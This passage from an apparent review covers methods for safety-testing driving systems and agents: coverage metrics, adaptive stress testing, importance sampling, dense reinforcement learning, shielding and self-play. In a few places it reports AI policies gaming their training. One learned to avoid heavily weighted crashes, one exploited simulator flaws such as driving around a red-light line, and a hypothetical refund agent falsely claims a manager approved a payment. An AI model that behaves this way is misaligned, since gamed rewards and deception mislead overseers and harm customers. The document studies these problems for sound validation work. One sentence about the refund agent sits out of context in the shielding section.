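| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest run with an average error within half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was closer to real footage, but it followed commands less well. In a closed-loop test, a system might brake in time while the generated video still shows the car hitting the vehicle ahead, and the simulator's error would then be counted as the system's failure. Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which human drivers chose the actions. The data contains few examples of actions that people rarely take, such as a hard swerve on an empty road, but a system under test may well take them.

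### Have the tests covered enough?

Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of situation that a set of tests includes. To measure it, testers usually divide each parameter into bins and count the bins that contain at least one run. For example, Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100% coverage of approach angle and initial distance because their more than 1,000 scenarios filled all eight angle bins and all nine distance bins. Since the bins for each parameter are counted separately, nine well-chosen runs could fill them all, but covering every combination of angle and distance would take at least 72 runs.

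*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) proposes a more informative measure, which counts combinations of features and lists the missing ones so that testers know what to simulate next. The measure still depends on a list of features that someone has drawn up. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) applied its measures to more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in ten categories and found that 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions. It left measuring the completeness of the data and scenarios for future research.

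Generated scenarios need an extra check, because a world model may not produce what the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might yield a daytime scene with only vehicles. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts requested, realised and valid scenarios separately. In its main experiment, 304 of 360 requests were fully realised and 56 only partly. A realised scenario is still not valid evidence if, for example, its collision results from a fault in the generated scene. The paper suggests stopping when new runs add hardly any valid coverage or new types of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, no required coverage bins are empty, and faulty scenes are rare. But if the generator cannot produce a certain kind of event, new runs will also stop adding coverage, and testing may look complete when it is not.

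Statistics can give some idea of what is missing from recorded traffic. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes a method that treats the recording as draws from an urn and calculates how many draws are needed to find a category of a given rarity. The arithmetic is the same as for death-free test miles. If a category accounts for one encounter in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

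*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation to machine-learning systems. The method uses the number of categories that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen category. If 50 categories have appeared once each in 10,000 encounters, that chance is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The estimate does not identify the unseen categories or measure how dangerous they might be. It also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample, so summer recordings cannot be used to estimate how often new categories would appear in winter.

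Neither method can count a difference that the categories don't record. If the only label is "pedestrian", a person in a T. rex costume is counted with thousands of other pedestrians, and no gap appears in the data. Adding a label for costumes would fix only that case. The categories can also leave out a whole dimension. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri and Arcaini, 2026) points out that common methods test one automated vehicle at a time, so they miss critical behaviour that arises when several interact. A set of tests could cover every listed combination of road, weather and speed without including two driverless cars that meet at a narrow gap and each wait for the other to go first.

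## How are rare failures found and their probability estimated?

A mature driving system passes nearly every scenario that testers generate, so testers use the results of earlier runs to choose what to simulate next. In the pedestrian example, the car passed with a robustness value of +0.67 when the pedestrian stepped out at 15 m and failed with −0.83 at 13.5 m. A straight line through those two results reaches zero at 14.33 m, which is exactly where failures begin in this simple case. Real searches are much harder because the tester can vary every move of every other road user at every time step, and a small change in one move may turn a pass with a wide margin into a crash.

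### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. In the table, x is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, and p(x) is how likely that sequence is in real operation.

| Task | What the tester wants | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Any x that makes the system break the requirement | What to repair or add to the training scenarios |
| Most-likely-failure analysis | The x with the highest p(x) among those that break it | Which failures to repair first |
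| Failure probability estimation | The total probability of every x that breaks it | Whether to release or certify the system |

Falsification can be too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search that accepts any failure may return hundreds of such crashes, and engineers learn little from them.

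Finding the most likely failure avoids this problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) notes that it also limits the probability of every other failure, since none can be more likely. But this limit applies to each sequence separately, and a decision about release requires the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 2,000 runs.

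### A tester that learns

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by turning the tester into a learning agent. The agent controls the disturbances, such as how a pedestrian walks or how much noise a sensor adds, while the system under test responds with its usual policy. Each run proceeds as follows:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed initial situation.
2. At each time step the agent chooses a disturbance, the system under test reacts, and the simulator computes the next moment.
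3. The simulator reports how probable that disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The agent receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in later runs.

Lee and colleagues define the reward as

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is how far it was from a failure
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s

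The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so the agent pays a penalty for each improbable disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum over a run measures how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose R_E is 100, d is in metres and a run has five steps:

| Run | Step probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
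| Ordinary driving | 0.5 at all five steps | −3.5 | Misses by 40 m | −43.5 |
| One wild swerve | 0.001 once, 0.5 four times | −9.7 | Collision | +90.3 |
| Two slightly unusual moves | 0.1 twice, 0.5 three times | −6.7 | Collision | +93.3 |

Both collisions score far above the miss, and the one with two slightly unusual moves scores higher than the swerve because it is 20 times as likely. The distance d lets the agent learn before it has found any failure, since a miss by 10 m scores better than a miss by 40 m. Failures are scored only by their likelihood, so a fatal crash scores no higher than an equally likely light one.

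Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent controlled how the pilots flew, but they always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

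The agent controlled the simulation by choosing seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random-number generator. It could not return the prototype directly to an earlier moment, because the prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. But the same seeds always produce the same flight, so the agent could replay a promising encounter up to any point and then vary what followed. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences. The search runs most simulations along the branches with the best rewards so far and some along branches it has rarely tried.

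The agent found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 search runs for each encounter. It found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random sampling on the two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time, and it found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the agent was searching for failures and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. The other 82 encounters are not necessarily safe, since the search could have missed failures in them.

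Several near collisions happened because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. By the time the pilot began to climb as instructed, the pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. In the three-aircraft encounters, conflicting coordination messages sometimes led the system to give all three pilots the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

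Other failures happened only when pilots did the opposite of their instruction before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly towards a nearby aircraft. ACAS X could prevent some of these by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts in normal flight. The designers therefore needed to know how likely such behaviour was. The simulator probably overestimated how likely sudden manoeuvres were, because it left out the early traffic warnings that make real pilots less likely to blunder.

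The same method can compare two systems by rewarding the agent for a failure in one and a safe outcome in the other. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. This agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The 28 cases show where ACAS X, though safer overall, does worse. For example, it tends to warn later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

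Koren and colleagues list two limitations of adaptive stress testing. It needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, since a wrong p(x | s) gives a wrong ranking of failures. It can also converge on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, in which case that failure's likelihood is not an upper bound on the likelihood of other failures.

### The cost of plain sampling

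To estimate the total probability of failure, the simplest method is to draw n scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in real operation and divide the number of failures by n. Suppose the true probability is p. Each run counts as 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the average is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the system fails once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs

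n = 100 / 0.0001 = 1,000,000 runs

The same arithmetic gives RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles for measuring a death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, the 20% margin equals 1.96 standard errors, which requires about 96 deaths. Human drivers average that many deaths over that distance.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. If q(x) is the probability of a sequence in the altered simulation, its weight is

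w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. The weight is a product over time steps. For example, if real drivers cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001 and the simulated driver does so with probability 0.5, a cut-in at that moment multiplies the weight by 0.002.

Suppose testers alter the traffic so that the system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 fails in half of its runs. Failures are now 5,000 times as common as in reality. If every kind of failure has become more common by the same factor, each has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. When 52 of 100 runs fail, the estimate is

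52 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.000104

which is close to the true value of 0.0001. The relative error follows from the earlier formula with 0.5 in place of p:

√(0.5 / (100 × 0.5)) = 0.1

A hundred runs therefore give the same 10% error as a million runs of plain sampling. This is close to the best case, because in practice the weights differ between failures and a few large weights can dominate the estimate.

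### Estimates that are too low and look precise

The correction works only if the altered simulation can produce every failure that could really happen. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states formally that q(x), the altered simulation's probability density, must be above zero for every such failure. If the simulation never produces one kind of failure, the estimate leaves out that failure's probability, and the omission can't be detected from the results.

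An importance-sampling estimate can be far off even when every kind of failure remains possible in the test. Suppose a system fails in one of every 10,000 runs, with a probability of 0.00007 for cut-in crashes and 0.00003 for pedestrian crashes. The testers make cut-in crashes happen in half the runs but leave the pedestrians unchanged. A pedestrian crash can still occur, with a weight of about 1, but a test of 100 runs has only a 0.3% chance of including one. The estimate is therefore almost always near 0.00007, which is 30% too low. If a test does include a pedestrian crash, the estimate jumps to about 0.01, which is about 100 times the true value. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer runs only one or a few.

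Adding runs makes this problem worse at first, because the apparent error shrinks before a pedestrian crash is likely to appear. At 1,000 runs, the cut-in estimate has an apparent error of only about 3%, but there is still a 97% chance that no pedestrian crash has appeared.

Delecki and colleagues tested a common method for estimating failure probability on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, with a total probability of about 2 in 100,000. The method adjusts the disturbances towards failures it has already found, and it learned to push the pendulum only one way. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, but they varied little between the ten trials of 50,000 samples each, so someone looking only at their agreement would have trusted them. Plain sampling with the same number of samples produces about one failure per trial on average,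 and its estimates varied so much that they were clearly unreliable.

Delecki and colleagues propose a method that chooses disturbances based on the current state and uses a training objective that favours covering all the failures. Its average error was 6% or less on the pendulum and three other problems: a car at a crosswalk, aircraft collision avoidance and a fighter jet's system for avoiding the ground. They could calculate these errors because failures in all four problems were common enough to count in ten million plain samples. This check would take too many samples for a system that fails once in a billion runs, so testers have to judge coverage in other ways.

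### Dense reinforcement learning

A drive through traffic contains thousands of decisions by other road users. If testers alter all of them, the weights become products of thousands of ratios and vary so much that the estimate is useless. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) avoids this problem by letting at most one other vehicle at a time depart from natural driving, and only at moments when a manoeuvre that real drivers make fairly often would be dangerous to the car under test.

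That method relied on hand-written rules for when the vehicle should attack. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this instead. Training was difficult because nearly all driving is uneventful. Moments when no manoeuvre by another driver can affect the chance of a crash in the next second or so add noise to the learning but no information about how to cause a crash. The team therefore removed these moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together, so that a crash at the end of a run affected the score of the last decisions that mattered, even if many uneventful moments had separated them from the crash.

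In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car on a three-lane highway and was rewarded whenever that car crashed. The filter removed 99.3% of time steps and 80.5% of complete runs. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

An estimate of the crash rate must account for different kinds of crashes, but traffic trained to cause as many crashes as possible might produce one easy kind repeatedly and miss the rest. Feng and colleagues had the network set only the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment, while all other vehicles drive naturally. The network receives zero reward for a run without a crash and a penalty for a run with one, and the penalty is larger when the crash has a large weight.

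With such a reward, the network could improve its score by avoiding the crashes with large weights, and the test would then underestimate the crash rate. This happened when the team let the network learn from runs it had produced itself. They prevented it by collecting the training runs with a fixed policy that tried a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. The network could no longer avoid the crashes in its data, so it could only reduce their weights by making those crashes more common in the final test.

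The table shows how many tests the trained traffic needed, compared with natural traffic, to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Experiment | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
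| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 in 6 million runs with natural traffic and 1 in 310 with trained traffic. If all crashes had had equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long. To check the estimates, the team also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic. The crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and by type and severity. However, the natural runs contain only about 37 crashes, which is few to divide among several types.

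The reported speed-up of 10³ to 10⁵ combines results from two settings. It was around 10³ in simulation with realistic traffic models, and 10⁵ on the test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles. Even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university team, so the track tests used simpler models of the surrounding traffic. The car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so these tests examined its driving decisions but not its ability to see. The speed-up excludes the computation for training the simulated traffic, which used 500 processor cores.

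The method still depends on recognising the critical moments. Testers often do this with a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the car under test. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that if the real car has weaknesses that the surrogate lacks, the test traffic will rarely expose them and the estimated crash rate may be too low, as with the pedestrians above. They combine several surrogates, which together cover more kinds of weakness, and adjust the mixture to the particular car as test results come in.

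### TeraSim

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator that the same University of Michigan research group built on these ideas. Feng and colleagues had altered only the behaviour of other vehicles. TeraSim adds pedestrians who run across the road against a red light, cyclists who swerve, and construction zones that close part or all of a road. Each event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. The designers set the probabilities to match real crash statistics, and dense reinforcement learning then raises them during a test. TeraSim also connects to other companies' driving software and to simulators that produce camera and lidar data.

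Sun and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found a crash that required two unlikely events in a row. Another vehicle cut in sharply, and the car running Autoware braked to a stop. After the other vehicle had gone, the car pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. The test would have counted as a success if it had ended after the cut-in.

Sun and colleagues also estimated Autoware's crash rate from about 6,000 runs, which took 936 hours on several cloud computers. They found 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect something. The researchers give no margin of error, but even a tenfold error would leave Autoware's crash rate far above a human driver's.

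### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Critics of adversarial testing often object that a tester who controls the traffic can make any car crash. If a simulated truck swerves into the car from two metres away, the result can't be used to judge the car's decisions. Penalising improbable disturbances helps, but some likely crashes are also unavoidable. For example, being hit from behind while waiting at a red light is fairly common, and the waiting driver can usually do nothing about it.

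Xiao and colleagues, whose comparison of reference drivers appeared earlier, designed their scenario generator, CARS, to answer this objection. At each time step, CARS rates every nearby vehicle by how threatening its position is, and another vehicle becomes the attacker if it stays the most threatening for five steps in a row. A learned traffic model generates plausible movements for the attacker, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them to cause a collision. A reference driver then repeats the encounter, and the collision counts against the system only if that driver avoids it.

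Applied to earlier generators, the same check supports the objection:

| Generator | Collisions the main reference driver would have avoided | Time steps with physically implausible motion by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

With each of the three earlier methods, the reference driver would also have crashed in more than half of the collisions. A team that counted them all as failures of its car would have spent much of its time on crashes it could not prevent. The result for CARS did not depend much on the car's planner, since the share stayed at 86% or above when Xiao and colleagues tested two other planners without retraining the attacker.

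The improvement seems to come from how the attacker approaches. The reward has terms for closing in on the car, staying near it and hitting it quickly, but none for responsibility. These terms favour a sustained approach, which gives a careful driver time to react, over a sudden swerve. CARS has so far used only one attacking vehicle at a time and no pedestrians or cyclists, so it does not cover many of the crashes that matter most in cities.

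The reference driver can also produce the wrong result. Sun and colleagues concluded that Autoware could have reduced the risk of its rear-end crash by pulling away sooner or not stopping completely. A reference driver that can only brake is poorly suited to judging such a case.

Testers should also include unavoidable crashes when they estimate a crash rate. These crashes injure people as badly as any others, and leaving them out makes the estimate lower than the rate passengers would experience. It makes sense to set them aside when choosing repairs, because no change to the car's last-second reactions would help.

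## How does a system learn safer decisions in simulation?

After testers find an avoidable failure, engineers usually try to train the system not to repeat it. In reinforcement learning they do this through the reward, which combines safety and every other aim in one number. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) gives a typical driving reward. The car gains points for progress and suitable speed, and loses points for drifting from the lane centre, jerky control, entering risky areas, hitting something or leaving the road. The penalty for entering risky areas lets the system learn from dangerous moments that don't end in a crash.

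### Why a penalty for accidents may not be enough

Suppose a risky manoeuvre, such as pulling out into a tight gap, gains 10 units of reward by saving time and causes a crash with probability 0.005. If the penalty for a crash is P, the manoeuvre is worth on average

10 − 0.005 × P

which is positive for any penalty below 2,000. A penalty of 1,000 looks severe next to a gain of 10, but the manoeuvre is still worth 5 units. A policy that maximises reward will take it every time and crash about once in 200 attempts.

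A penalty of 3,000 stops this manoeuvre, but a similar one with a crash probability of 0.003 still increases the expected reward. Any finite penalty leaves some risk worth taking, and a very large penalty can make staying parked the best choice. The policy also has to learn the risk from experience. In 100 attempts at the original manoeuvre, there is a 61% chance of no crash, so the manoeuvre can look harmless however large the penalty is.

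In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) measured how penalties affect behaviour by giving each simulated car a random penalty weight between 0 and 1. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs chosen at random would include such a car. Raising the weight for driving off the road above 0.25 made no further difference.

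### Setting a limit on the cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from the reward. Engineers define a cost, such as the number of crashes, and set a limit on it:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected reward, J_C is its expected cost and d is the limit on that cost. Engineers state how many crashes are acceptable, much as a regulator sets a permitted failure rate, instead of having to decide how much reward to deduct for each crash.

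A common training method turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size changes during training. The policy maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where λ is called the multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The penalty λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it. The step size η controls how fast λ changes.

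Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 opportunities for the risky manoeuvre, λ starts at 0 and η is 50,000. At first the policy always takes the manoeuvre, so its crash rate is 0.005 and each update raises λ by 50,000 × 0.004 = 200. Once λ passes 2,000, the expected crash penalty outweighs the manoeuvre's benefit and the policy stops taking it. The crash rate drops to zero, and each update then lowers λ by 50 until the benefit outweighs the penalty again.

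The method has found the threshold of 2,000 without anyone calculating it. But λ keeps moving around that value, and the policy takes the manoeuvre in about one round in five. The average crash rate across all these rounds is 0.001, exactly the limit, but each version of the policy either has a crash rate five times the limit or never takes the manoeuvre. Engineers therefore need to test the version they intend to release, because its crash rate may differ from the training average.

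If training succeeds, the policy meets the limit on average in the training simulator. Any single run can still end in a crash, and a group such as wheelchair users may need its own limit. The harm being limited must also happen often enough to measure. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, most training rounds would contain no deaths and λ would fall to zero. Engineers must then limit something more frequent, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian, and assume that fewer close passes means fewer deaths.

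### Blocking unsafe actions

Shielding puts a separate check between the policy and the controls. The policy proposes an action, and the check predicts its outcome and substitutes a safe action if the proposed one fails. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a safety layer that screens several paths proposed by the planner for collisions and other basic violations before the truck commits to one.

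The check must cover more than the next moment. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car travels at 10 m/s and needs 13.33 m to stop, or 14.33 m if it must leave a one-metre gap. A check that covered only the next 0.1 s would let the car continue until it was about 2 m from the pedestrian. A proper shield allows an action only if the car can still stop safely afterwards. If the car starts in a safe state and every allowed action leaves a safe option, the car never breaks the requirement, whatever the policy has learned.

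This is a much stronger guarantee than an average limit, but it depends on correct information about braking, the surroundings and what other people might do. If a wet road reduces braking from 6 to 4 m/s², the car needs 17.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A shield still set for dry-road braking would allow that speed with 14.33 m clear, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 5 m/s. The shield must also allow for people hidden between parked vehicles. However, if it guards against the worst that everyone might do, it may leave the car with no acceptable way to move.

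A program can stop the refund agent from sending money to any account other than the one that paid, however persuasive the customer is, but no check that simple can catch deceptive messages.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's details from one training run to the next so that the policy can't rely on any particular setting. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random tyre friction between 0.7 and 1.3 and multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy did not receive these values. Policies trained without the variation in steering and acceleration steered too much or too little in CARLA, a separate simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics, so they made no meaningful progress there.

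The variation also makes a cautious policy slower. On a bend with a radius of 20 m, a car can hold the road at up to about 16 m/s with a friction coefficient of 1.3 but only 11.7 m/s with a coefficient of 0.7. A policy that can't tell which applies has to take the bend at 11.7 m/s or less to be safe in both cases.

At best, domain randomisation produces a policy that performs well on average over the ranges used in training, with no guarantee for any particular setting. Engineers hope that real conditions fall within those ranges. Sisask and colleagues want to deploy their system in Tartu, Estonia, where roads freeze in winter. Friction on ice can be as low as 0.15, far outside their training range, and a car could then take the same bend at no more than about 5.4 m/s.

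### Retraining on failures

Engineers can also choose training scenarios based on the policy's failures. They find these failures, explain or group them, generate related scenarios, then retrain and retest the policy. Explanations are useful because similar crashes can have different causes. For example, one car may have failed to detect a wrong-way driver, while another detected the driver but braked too late.

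*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated this cycle. A program records which parts of the camera image influenced the policy, how uncertain the policy's commands were and how abruptly they changed. A vision-language model uses this record to diagnose the failure, and a language model plans new scenarios that target the weakness. The team checked the explanations on one driving sequence. Masking the image regions that the program had marked as important changed the steering, while masking random regions had little effect.

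Retraining on scenarios generated by SPHINX raised the share of dangerous scenarios that four driving systems completed without an infraction from 22–37% to 86–93%. Retraining on scenarios from two earlier generators raised it to only 42–70%. But the test scenarios came from the same three generators, so the retrained systems may have done well partly because the tests resembled their training. Do and colleagues report no results on scenarios from any other source.

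In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) took ordinary recorded street scenes, placed a vehicle on a collision course or in the car's path, and paired each scene with a response that avoids the crash. They retrained two planners on 100 of these scenarios and 100 ordinary scenes. They then tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator that renders images by a different method, with 2,000 runs for each version of a planner.

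| Planner | All collisions | Frontal | Stationary obstacle | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, before | 52.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive, after | 28.2% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% |
| UniAD, before | 66.7% | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
| UniAD, after | 65.2% | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% |

The gains held for SparseDrive but almost disappeared for UniAD, although an open-loop test had suggested the opposite. In that test, UniAD's distance from the safe path after three seconds fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m, while SparseDrive's rose from 1.97 m to 2.39 m. SparseDrive may have done better because it chooses from a set of possible paths, to which the team had added evasive ones. However, adding those paths without retraining raised the collision rate to 57.0%.

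Even the SparseDrive result is probably somewhat optimistic. The team selected the version with the best closed-loop performance, and both simulators reconstruct scenes from the same collection of recordings, nuScenes. In ordinary traffic, the retrained planner also strayed 1.62 m from human drivers' paths after three seconds, compared with 0.95 m before retraining.

Adding dangerous scenarios to the training data does not necessarily make a system safer. In *RiskStage* (2026), three driving models had the fewest collisions on the project's own adversarial test when all the retraining data was adversarial, but in closed-loop tests in another simulator, they scored best when only 25% or 50% of it was. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that scenarios the car could survive were better for training than unrestricted attacks. Its best policy still crashed in 11.8% of normal scenarios and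 31.4% of adversarial ones.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) warns that if the attacker seeks only collisions, the policy may learn to avoid them but remain prone to other failures, such as leaving the road. A policy's weaknesses also change as it improves, so the method in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) evaluates the policy again after each training round before generating more scenarios.

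### Self-play at large scale

In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that training gets harder automatically because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The best-known driving example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). One policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each receives different reward weights, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The policy is not given the other road users' weights, so it has to cope with drivers it cannot predict.

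A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. As in dense reinforcement learning, the training program discards uninformative moments, which make up as much as 80% of the data. The team used no recordings of human driving or scripted scenarios.

The policy nevertheless learned to merge in turn, cross oncoming traffic and plan a new route around an obstruction 150 m ahead. Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. Cars in the far lane could not merge reliably after 3 million km of training, but every car got through after 90 million km.

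Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three external benchmarks without further training, and it outperformed the best specialised system on each. On nuPlan, which uses recorded urban driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The team judged nine of them unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and attributed the rest to other road users. On Waymax, which also uses real recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team considered five avoidable and the policy's fault. The developers made these judgements themselves, although the scenarios came from outside the team. The third benchmark, CARLA, is less independent because GIGAFLOW trained on altered versions of its maps.

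The often-quoted figure of 3 million km between incidents is weaker evidence. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured it in GIGAFLOW itself, with less noise than in training and every road user set to prioritise safety. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with people who are distracted or drunk. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so the figure is little evidence of how safely a car would drive if it had to detect them with cameras.

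Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, with models about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. They scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Their policy also learned its own rules for giving way. In 63 scenarios with a main road and a side road, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scenario.

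Such a rule works when every driver is a copy of the same policy, but a human on the side road would not expect it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general limitation of pure self-play and add a small amount of human driving data to address it.

### When another language model simulates the workplace

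Building a realistic software environment for a language-model agent takes a lot of engineering. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) replaced the environment with a second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. This model receives descriptions of the available tools, one sample run and everything that has happened so far. If the agent requests a customer's details, for example, o4-mini writes a plausible record. At the end, o4-mini judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

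The team first trained a small open model on written examples of office work, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that needed one application. The table shows the model's success on harder OfficeBench tasks, which involve applications such as email, calendars and spreadsheets.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
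| Examples, then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Examples, then practice in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulated environment seems to have worked better because the feedback was more detailed. The real environment returned a fixed error message, while o4-mini, which simulated it, gave specific reasons, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service, reinforcement learning in the simulated environment raised scores by only about two to three percentage points.

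Li and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may be biased and differ from real deployments. An agent might come to depend on helpful explanations that real software doesn't give, or on customer records that are always complete and consistent. Using the same model to produce the feedback and decide the reward adds another risk. If o4-mini accepts the refund agent's false statement that a manager approved a payment, training will reward the agent for making that statement.

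These results also measure whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they do so safely. Making an agent safer this way would require a reward that penalizes violations such as deception, which are hard to judge. The same applies to training on simulated moral dilemmas, which a later section discusses.

### Why the training simulator makes a poor test

A policy trained in simulation can learn behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. A test in the same simulator would have counted these as fast drives without accidents.

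Another error involved red lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars went around the line by using the oncoming lane. A test with the same rule would have missed this, but CARLA uses a different rule and recorded a violation. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to cars going around the line. Most of the others occurred because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. A second simulator can therefore report failures that only reflect a different definition of a violation, so someone has to review the runs to distinguish these from real errors.

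Other agents in the simulator can cause the same problem. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained against a single opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost to an agent trained through self-play by 0.7 to 14.3.

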